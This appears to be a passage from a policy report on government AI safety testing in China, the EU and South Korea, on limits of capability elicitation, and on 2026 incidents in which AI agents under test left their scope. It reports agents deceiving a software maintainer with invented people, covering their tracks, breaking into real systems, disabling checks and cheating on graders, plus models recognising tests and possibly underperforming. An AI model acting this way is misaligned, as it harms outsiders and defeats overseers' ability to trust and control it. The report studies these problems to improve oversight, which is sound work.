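
The most regular safety tests come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that companies register to take part, and that CAICT issues certificates and publicises results. In July 2025 CAICT published results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". The "controllable" rating describes the model's level of risk and is not evidence that anyone could stop or correct it.

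CAICT did not name the models behind most of the results in its wider safety report of November 2025. It found, for example, that one unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced 200% more harmful content when users tried to elicit it. A customer or foreign regulator cannot act on such a finding.

According to the same report, researchers at Peking University found that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree could send DeepSeek's R1 into reasoning that it could not end. An operator can easily deal with this by limiting the length of the output, but it shows that a model can fail to stop without any intention to resist.

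Another body under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts in 2026 to build a new safety benchmark. The South China Morning Post lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654-2025, which the same body helped draft, has the same number of each, so the two lists of risks are probably the same or very similar.

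In July 2026, the standards committee TC260 published a draft method for grading AI applications. Developers and operators would look at where an application is used, what it does, and how capable and autonomous it is. They would then grade each risk by its probability and severity, using five grades from "low" to "extraordinarily major". The application's overall grade would be that of its worst risk.

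For now, this is only a draft about sorting applications into grades. A company could use it to determine that an autonomous agent in a hospital needs more care than a translation tool, but not whether staff could stop the agent. The grades could become important for control if regulators required stronger oversight for the higher ones, as China Briefing thinks they may.

### Whether binding Chinese tests cover loss of control

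No binding Chinese test appears to cover loss of control. It is not one of the 31 risks in the standard that supports filing, and the capability standard does not measure it. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 discusses it, but the Framework is guidance. Sheehan and Singer note that the Framework also calls for an AI safety assessment system, which suggests that its drafters did not think existing arrangements were sufficient.

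Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, similarly says in an interview summarised by ChinAI that Chinese regulation does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models. Zhang says it depends mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting to the government in time. The government would therefore rely mainly on a developer to report that its model was evading oversight.

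This could change quickly, because Chinese officials often turn guidance into standards. The first version of the Framework came out in September 2024, and within four months TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content are already in effect. But Sheehan and Singer point out that the main motive for China's binding AI rules has been control over politically sensitive content. The industry ministry's planned benchmark, announced well after Framework 2.0, still has no separate dimension for loss of control.

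### What the EU requires developers to test

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest model rules only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER bill. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk, and open-source models are not exempt.

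Officials can apply a computing threshold before anyone has tested the model, but it is a crude measure of danger. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the legal research group LawAI predicts that more efficient methods will soon produce models that outperform today's best despite being trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. LawAI is discussing a Californian law, but the same trend could let dangerous models fall below the European threshold.

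Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The developer must also assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act leaves the details to standards and to the Code of Practice, which developers may sign and follow to show that they comply.

The Code requires every signatory to examine the risk of loss of control, along with three others: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must consider whether a model has abilities such as evading human oversight or replicating itself, and propensities such as resisting changes to its goals. According to LawAI, the Code calls for test results from a "fully elicited" model, one that testers have pushed to show the most it can do.

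On paper, this is much closer to a test of controllability than anything in the Chinese standards or the American order. Its main weakness is that each developer defines the level of risk it will accept. Two companies could find the same tendency to evade oversight in their models, make opposite decisions about releasing them, and both claim to have followed the Code.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in November that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026), but Article 55 does not mention outside experts. The Code explicitly requires them, except when a model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or when the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A developer that has not signed the Code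 could argue that testing by its own staff satisfies Article 55.

### The Commission's power to test and to act

Before August 2026, the Commission, much like UK AISI, could request access to models but not require it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos.

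Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August. A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains, but these powers took effect on schedule. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes them as a sequence of three, to be used in order of severity:

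1. The Commission's AI Office demands documents and information from a developer.
2. The AI Office evaluates the model itself or has independent experts do so.
3. The Commission requires the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it.

The second power, set out in the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or if the developer's information is insufficient to judge compliance. The reason would typically be an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission can demand access through an API (the interface that programs use to communicate with a model) or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. It must give its reasons and a deadline, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

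An ordinary customer interface might show the AI Office only the safeguarded model. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" probably also covers access to a version without safeguards or to the weights, but a developer might dispute this on security grounds.

Timing is a bigger weakness, because the Act does not require the Commission's approval before a launch. Virkkunen, quoted in AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, says that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Under the Code, signatories must give the AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it, so officials may not receive the evidence until the day of release. China's filing system avoids this delay for the risks it tests.

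The highest fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that would be $1.5 billion. Withdrawal, another available sanction, would work well for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not for one with open weights.

### How the Commission has used its powers

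The Commission has so far used only its power to demand information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets. One set covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, while the other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

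On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and whether any had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

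Formal investigations may follow. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the investigations as imminent, but they had still not begun.

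There is no public sign that the Commission has evaluated a model under Article 92, ordered a developer to reduce a risk, or withdrawn a model. It is still preparing to do its own testing. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was setting up secure test environments and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, with model testing among his subjects, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

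With no test so far, Europe's assurance about control still comes almost entirely from developers' own evaluations and the outside evaluators they choose. The power could still prove useful, since four months is a short time for a new regulator. Using Article 92 against an American company for the first time could be politically damaging, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

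### Incident reports and internal models

Incident reports could partly make up for weak testing, because they show what a model did when it had a real opportunity. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents", but LawAI finds a gap in the definition, which legislators wrote for finished AI systems. It covers death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If "property" means physical objects, as it seems to, an agent could break into another company's computers without the developer having to report it.

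The Commission has tried to close the gap through guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. The Code contains similar wording. Neither document binds a court, so a company could still contest this wider reading of the law.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 to the AI Office, but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded the public software repository RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The AI Office can hardly judge whether a company controls its agents if the company decides which incidents to report.

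The Act is also limited because it applies mainly to models on the EU market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. LawAI thinks the Act probably covered the incident because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public in July, was also involved. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI might have had no duty to report.

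LawAI recommends extending the duty to internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU. It also suggests protecting companies from sanctions for incidents they report, as aviation regulators do. With that protection, regulators would probably hear about more failures, but they would give up some of their power to punish careless companies.

### South Korea's duties for very large models

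South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life. They must also have arrangements to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on how they meet these duties. The law does not prescribe a test for loss of control or require the ministry to test the systems.

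The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A corrective order would matter far more to a leading developer than the fine.

### Readiness in 24 countries

These three systems are unusual. The World Internet Conference's survey of 24 countries gives a rough idea of what governments have in place more generally. The researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They grouped the questions under 22 indicators in six areas and graded each country on each indicator from S (the best) to D. They treated an S or an A as a "relatively stable" arrangement. The survey covers laws and institutions in place on 31 August 2026,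 and actions such as enforcement since January 2024. It does not rank the countries or score them overall.

| Indicator | Countries with an S or A, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Disclosure and records of safety commitments | 10 |
| Reporting of incidents and near-misses | 6 |
| Risk mitigation, permission limits and control over deployment | 5 |

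Countries did best on institutions, where 51% of the grades were S or A, compared with 36% for verification and compliance and 34% for technical safety and evaluation. More than 40% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for independent verification, but fewer than 40% had them for red-teaming and other tests of whole systems. Governments have evidently found it easier to write standards than to build teams that can test models.

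The result for control over deployment is the most relevant to whether a state can act on a bad finding. To get an S or an A, a country needs arrangements for suspending, withdrawing or taking over an AI system, and its authorities must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted one since 2024. Even the five countries that met these conditions may not be able to contain a dangerous agent, because the survey also counts decisions by data protection authorities. Italy's order blocking DeepSeek's chatbot over privacy in January 2025 seems to qualify.

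The survey has other limits, and its methodology lists several of them. An arrangement may exist even if the researchers found no evidence of it. They chose the 24 countries partly because public information was available, and only three are in the lower-middle-income or low-income groups. France, Germany and Italy all get credit for the same EU rules, so a single law can improve three countries' grades.

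The grades also depend on whether tests exist rather than on how good they are. A country can earn an A for red-teaming if its institutions, including companies, have published adversarial tests of particular models and evaluations of whole systems or agents. A country whose government tested models thoroughly in secret could therefore get a lower grade than one whose companies had published several superficial tests.

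## Whether tests find everything a model can do

A law can require a developer to test a model, and an agreement can give officials access to it, but neither ensures that the test shows everything the model can do. Testers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show its full ability. If they do it badly, the score will be too low.

### One cyber test from start to finish

UK AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" to find out whether a model could take over a company's network by itself. In the scenario, an attacker already has access to a small, weakly defended network and directs a model to do the rest. The simulated attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The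 next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

At each stage of designing the test, a different choice could have made the same models look weaker:

| Stage | UK AISI's choice | How ability could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | The attacker is already inside the network | A model that starts outside may fail to get in and never show what it can do inside |
| Tasks | 32 linked steps | One step that the model cannot do hides its ability at all the later ones |
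| Scaffold | Tools for running commands and, in similar tests, automatic summaries of earlier work | Without summaries, a long attack outgrows the text a model can process at once |
| Computation | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | No model finished with less than 30 million |
| Attempts | 10 | A model that succeeds 5% of the time still has a 60% chance of failing all ten |
| Scoring | Steps completed, as well as complete attacks | If only complete attacks count, Opus 4.6 scores zero |
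| Threshold | None | Mythos Preview would pass a threshold of one success, but not one of success in half its attempts |

The computing budget alone makes a large difference to test results. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps when it had up to 100 million tokens, compared with 9.8 with 10 million, according to an earlier paper from UK AISI.

The institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", shows how one hard step can keep a test from measuring a model's ability at later steps. The range simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the first version of Mythos Preview failed it. But the model got stuck in the part that involves ordinary IT systems, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment.

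The test could also overstate what a model can do. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended systems, and left open whether it could break into well-defended ones.

### More computation and better scaffolds

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores depend on the computing budget. The researchers ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times and could submit many answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was right.

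| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

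The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely. Evaluators already give models large budgets on the two software benchmarks, which helps explain the small gains there. On HealthBench, by contrast, the larger budget was more than 600 times the usual one but made almost no difference.

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers added 25.2 points when it learned whether each one was right, but only 9.3 when it did not. Testing with feedback is realistic for hacking, since hackers usually find out quickly whether an attack has worked, but less so for laboratory work, where someone following a model's advice may wait weeks for a result. McFadyen and colleagues also gave full credit if any submission was correct, which can overstate what a user would get from a model that finds the right answer and then abandons it.

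Models do much better on hacking tests when they have a larger token budget. UK AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a government that keeps its test budget fixed will tend to underestimate each generation of models by more than the last.

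UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that an attempt with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a danger threshold. But each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so finding the last few points is expensive.

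A different scaffold can matter as much as a larger budget. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, with the benchmark's standard scaffold and nearly 100% with a custom one (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The standard scaffold allows fairer comparisons between models, but a security agency needs to know the score with the custom scaffold because it better shows what a model can do.

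### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the kinds of access a developer can give outside testers. The more testers can see and change, the more confident they can be that a low score reflects a real limit in the model.

| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can conclude |
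|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests with all safeguards on | What an ordinary customer can get, but not how much the safeguards hide |
| Version with safeguards removed | Ask for dangerous work without being refused | Whether the model fails because it is unable or because it refuses |
| Reasoning traces | Read the working that the model writes before it answers | Why it failed, if it wrote down the reason |
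| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | A more reliable upper estimate of its ability |
| Internal activations | Inspect or alter the numbers the model computes as it works | Whether it represents something internally that it does not write down |
| Full access to the weights and training signals | Design new kinds of training and attack | The most accurate estimate available, though still not proof |

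Charnock and colleagues call the first three kinds "black-box" access, because the tester still sees only text. "Grey-box" access adds fine-tuning and a limited view of the internals, and "white-box" access adds full use of them. Their three access levels, AL1 to AL3, combine these types of access with increasing amounts of information about the model's training, safeguards and earlier test results. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 for cases such as when a release depends on the result.

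By that standard, a government deciding whether a leading model is safe to release should have white-box access. Developers have given the American testing centre versions of their models with weakened safeguards, which are valuable but count only as black-box access. Developers can offer more access without handing over the weights by letting testers work through a special interface or on the company's premises, which reduces the risk of theft.

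Testers also need time. The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build a scaffold to suit the model or rerun tests that went wrong. But over a longer period, the developer may change the model and release a version the evaluators did not test.

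### Models that recognise a test

Many models can tell when someone is testing them, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers first found which questions about a transcript's origin worked best for each model, then asked it up to five of them.

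They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

These figures probably overstate how often models recognise a test unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model's answer does not show whether it recognised the test while doing the original task. On the other hand, Li and colleagues had to assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has verified.

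Evaluators can also check whether a model says, unprompted, that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from doing so in 20% of cases to 80% during training. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the activations of Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness, so a tester with only the reasoning traces would have missed most of it.

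Recognising a test made at least one model, OpenAI's o3, behave considerably better. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this by editing o3's reasoning. When they removed its thoughts about being tested, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Other studies have found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how they complied with requests, and another in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little influence on their behaviour. The direction of the effect also varies. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* describes an experiment in which models were told that safety researchers were about to review their answers. Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage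 points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while the Chinese model Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely.

To correct for awareness, testers would therefore have to measure its effect separately for each model and kind of test, rather than add a fixed margin to every result. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities, and testers have no reliable way to detect this.

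In at least one case, an evaluator decided that its own results were weak evidence. Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. It found no egregious misalignment, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes this passage from Anthropic's system card. The inconclusive result was useful, and a government that required every test to end in a pass or a fail would lose that information.

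### Cheating and leaked answers

Models can also score highly on a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports what the American testing centre found when it searched its old test records in 2025. The paper distinguishes between solution contamination, where a model finds the answer somewhere it should not have looked, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring software without doing the task.

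The records contained examples of both. OpenAI's GPT-5 found a published walkthrough of a hacking puzzle online and submitted the answer. GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular software flaw to make a server unresponsive, but it overwhelmed the server with random data instead. OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a check fail, but it disabled the check.

Successful cheating was fairly rare. It accounted for at least 0.1% to 0.3% of the records on two public benchmarks and at least 4.8% on the centre's private version of CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks. CAISI said failed attempts were much more common.

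When UK AISI tested newer models on hacking tasks, it looked for attempted as well as successful cheating. All five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that, when asked afterwards, the models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and that their reasoning often did not mention it. The institute therefore has people and software check what the models did.

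Even when testers catch the cheating, they have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks at a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

Counting a shortcut as a success credits the model with an ability it has not shown, but counting it as a failure may underestimate a model that might have completed the task honestly had the shortcut not been there. Some shortcuts also take skill. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. A security agency might find that extraction more worrying than failure at the original task.

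Testers can make cheating harder by restricting a model's internet access. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says the centre now runs its coding tests offline and, in its hacking tests, allows internet access only for installing software and visiting approved sites. But real hackers can use the whole internet, so a restricted test may underestimate what they could do with the model.

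More open conditions have risks of their own. In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that its agents had taken unauthorised actions after it deliberately gave them open internet access and turned off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*.

Answers can also leak into a model's training data before the test begins. The usual defence is to keep some questions secret. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, along with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20.

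Comparing results on the secret problems with results on those OpenAI could see helps test whether a model had memorised the answers. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the secret problems (25%) and three of the others (11%). A model that had memorised answers would be expected to do better on the problems OpenAI could see. Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small effect from leaked answers, but leaks do not explain most of the score.

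### Tests that become too easy

FrontierMath Tier 4 also shows how quickly a test can stop being difficult for models. Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with problems meant to challenge models for years. The best score was then about 5%, and GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% in a single run. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*).

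A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It can still show that a weaker model has caught up, but not how far the best models have gone beyond it. Two models that both score 98% could differ greatly on harder problems.

Security tests are also becoming too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete "The Last Ones", which no model could finish only months earlier. This gives governments a clear answer on whether a model can take over a weakly defended network. They need a harder test to find out whether a model can defeat trained defenders, and UK AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

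If officials wait until a test is saturated before they start designing a harder one, they may have to judge one or more new models without a useful measure. They can avoid this by keeping tests in reserve, including some that no current model can pass.

### How far better testing narrows the gap

Evaluators can reasonably reply that these problems come from poor testing and that better methods exist. They can keep raising the computing budget until the score stops improving, fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, and use problems that nobody outside the testing team has seen. If they have access to the model's activations, they can also suppress its awareness of being tested. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased, so the ordinary tests had understated them.

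Limited access time is a bigger obstacle to long tests than money. UK AISI estimates that tasks which take a person a week require billions of tokens. It paid $10 for 50 million tokens, which is $200 per billion. At that price, running 100 such tasks ten times each, with a billion tokens per attempt, would cost $200,000, or 2% of the American centre's annual budget. The newest models may cost several times more, but testing a few important releases a year would still be affordable. Fitting long runs into a week of access, with time to fix mistakes and rerun the tests, would be much harder.

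Each method also has a limit that more money would not remove. When a score stops improving, testers know only that more computation does not help with that scaffold, and someone may build a better scaffold after the release. Fine-tuning works best with good training examples, which testers lack for a kind of attack that no one has carried out. Secret problems prevent memorisation, but a model may still recognise them as a test. Testers who run these problems on the developer's servers also need some assurance that the company will not keep copies.

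These limits matter less when a model fails even the easy parts of an attack, which is the wide safety margin that Clymer and colleagues recommend. A government has much less reason for confidence if the model completes 22 of 32 steps and is still improving when the budget runs out. The leading models have reached or passed that point in hacking, so a finding that one of them lacks some further dangerous ability deserves little weight unless the testers had deep access and enough time to use it.

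## Whether test results show that a model is controllable

If a government's tests accurately show what a model can do and how it behaved in every trial, there are two ways to argue from them that the model is controllable. One is that the model is too weak to escape, and the other is that it will behave well in use because it behaved well in tests. In 2026, models under test attacked real people and companies, which exposed weak points in both arguments.

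### The argument from weakness

The first argument has three premises:

1. Escaping human control takes certain abilities, such as breaking out of a sandbox, obtaining money and computing power, or avoiding detection.
2. The model lacks at least one ability that it could not do without.
3. Nothing in use makes up for the lack, such as a better scaffold, a careless operator or help from another agent.

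If all three are true, the model's propensities hardly matter, because people can override whatever it does.

It has become hard to show that the leading models lack a vital ability. ARY News reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview took over UK AISI's simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the first version. The premise that nothing makes up for a missing ability is easier to overlook. It depends on the people and systems around the model, so testing the model alone cannot establish it.

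### The argument from good behaviour

The second argument has four premises:

1. The model behaved well in the tests.
2. The tests included the kinds of situation that matter in use.
3. The model did not behave well merely because it recognised a test.
4. Its good behaviour carries over to situations that nobody tested.

Test results by themselves show only that a model behaved well in the situations tested. Concluding that it will stay controllable in use also requires assuming that it will behave well in situations nobody tested. That assumption could hold even for a very capable model, but it probably gets harder to support as models improve, because people give more capable models longer tasks and wider permissions, which take them further from what the testers tried.

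### The incident at UK AISI

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing one of its cyber ranges with a new one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, and each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The developers' cyber filters were off, and the agents had open internet access so that they could download tools.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions that AISI recorded, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models stayed within scope in all 44 of their combined runs. That is only about nine runs each, and nine runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. These results therefore don't establish that any of those five was safer than Mythos 5, which failed in 21% of its runs.

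In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. Outsiders had meanwhile prevented the worst outcomes, because the maintainer refused the code and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

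The model, the test and the institute all contributed to the misbehavior. Mythos 5 used deception to pursue its task without being told to. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the rules, but some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It also admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

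The institute has since searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Ticong reports that Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations, so the incident reduced outside testing, at least for a time.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's own tests

A September assessment by Anthropic covers four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems. The incidents occurred in seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Irregular, an outside firm, built all the exercises, which asked the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret data. The prompts did not say which systems were in scope. They said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

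| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Entered an outsider's machine and read one person's data | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | It lost access |
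| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials in the exercise gave access to the real internet | Published a malicious software package and entered a security firm's database | The session timed out |

Fifteen outside systems installed the Mythos 5 package, which the model had published on PyPI, a public repository. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms that examine new software. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

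Anthropic did not notice any of the four break-ins at the time. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July, although the earliest of these dated from April. Two of the affected organisations had not detected anything either, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In August, the company found the fourth break-in, which dated from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

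Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. A critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, says the company gave Congress a similar explanation in a letter and later retreated from it. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way.

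Its evidence came largely from replaying the runs with changes. Researchers showed each piece of output from the original run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the output as coming from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly recognised signs of real systems in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. When the researchers added stronger hints that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be real more often but was about as likely to continue as before.

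Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real and assumed that it had permission to attack. In replays, it engaged with the company's system about 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when a notice on the system said that access was not permitted, and most of the remaining engagement was harmless reading. A firm instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero. A clearer prompt would probably have prevented the incident.

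The research model's decision to stop counts as a good result in the table, but it may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. When the instructions let it give up without penalty, however, it always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. An impossible task with no permitted exit seems to be either a particularly bad test environment or a particularly revealing one.

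### The OpenAI, Meta and Google cases

Axios notes that OpenAI's models gained internet access in the Hugging Face break-in by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's models already had access through a misconfiguration. The OpenAI case is therefore better evidence of a model's ability to get past a barrier.

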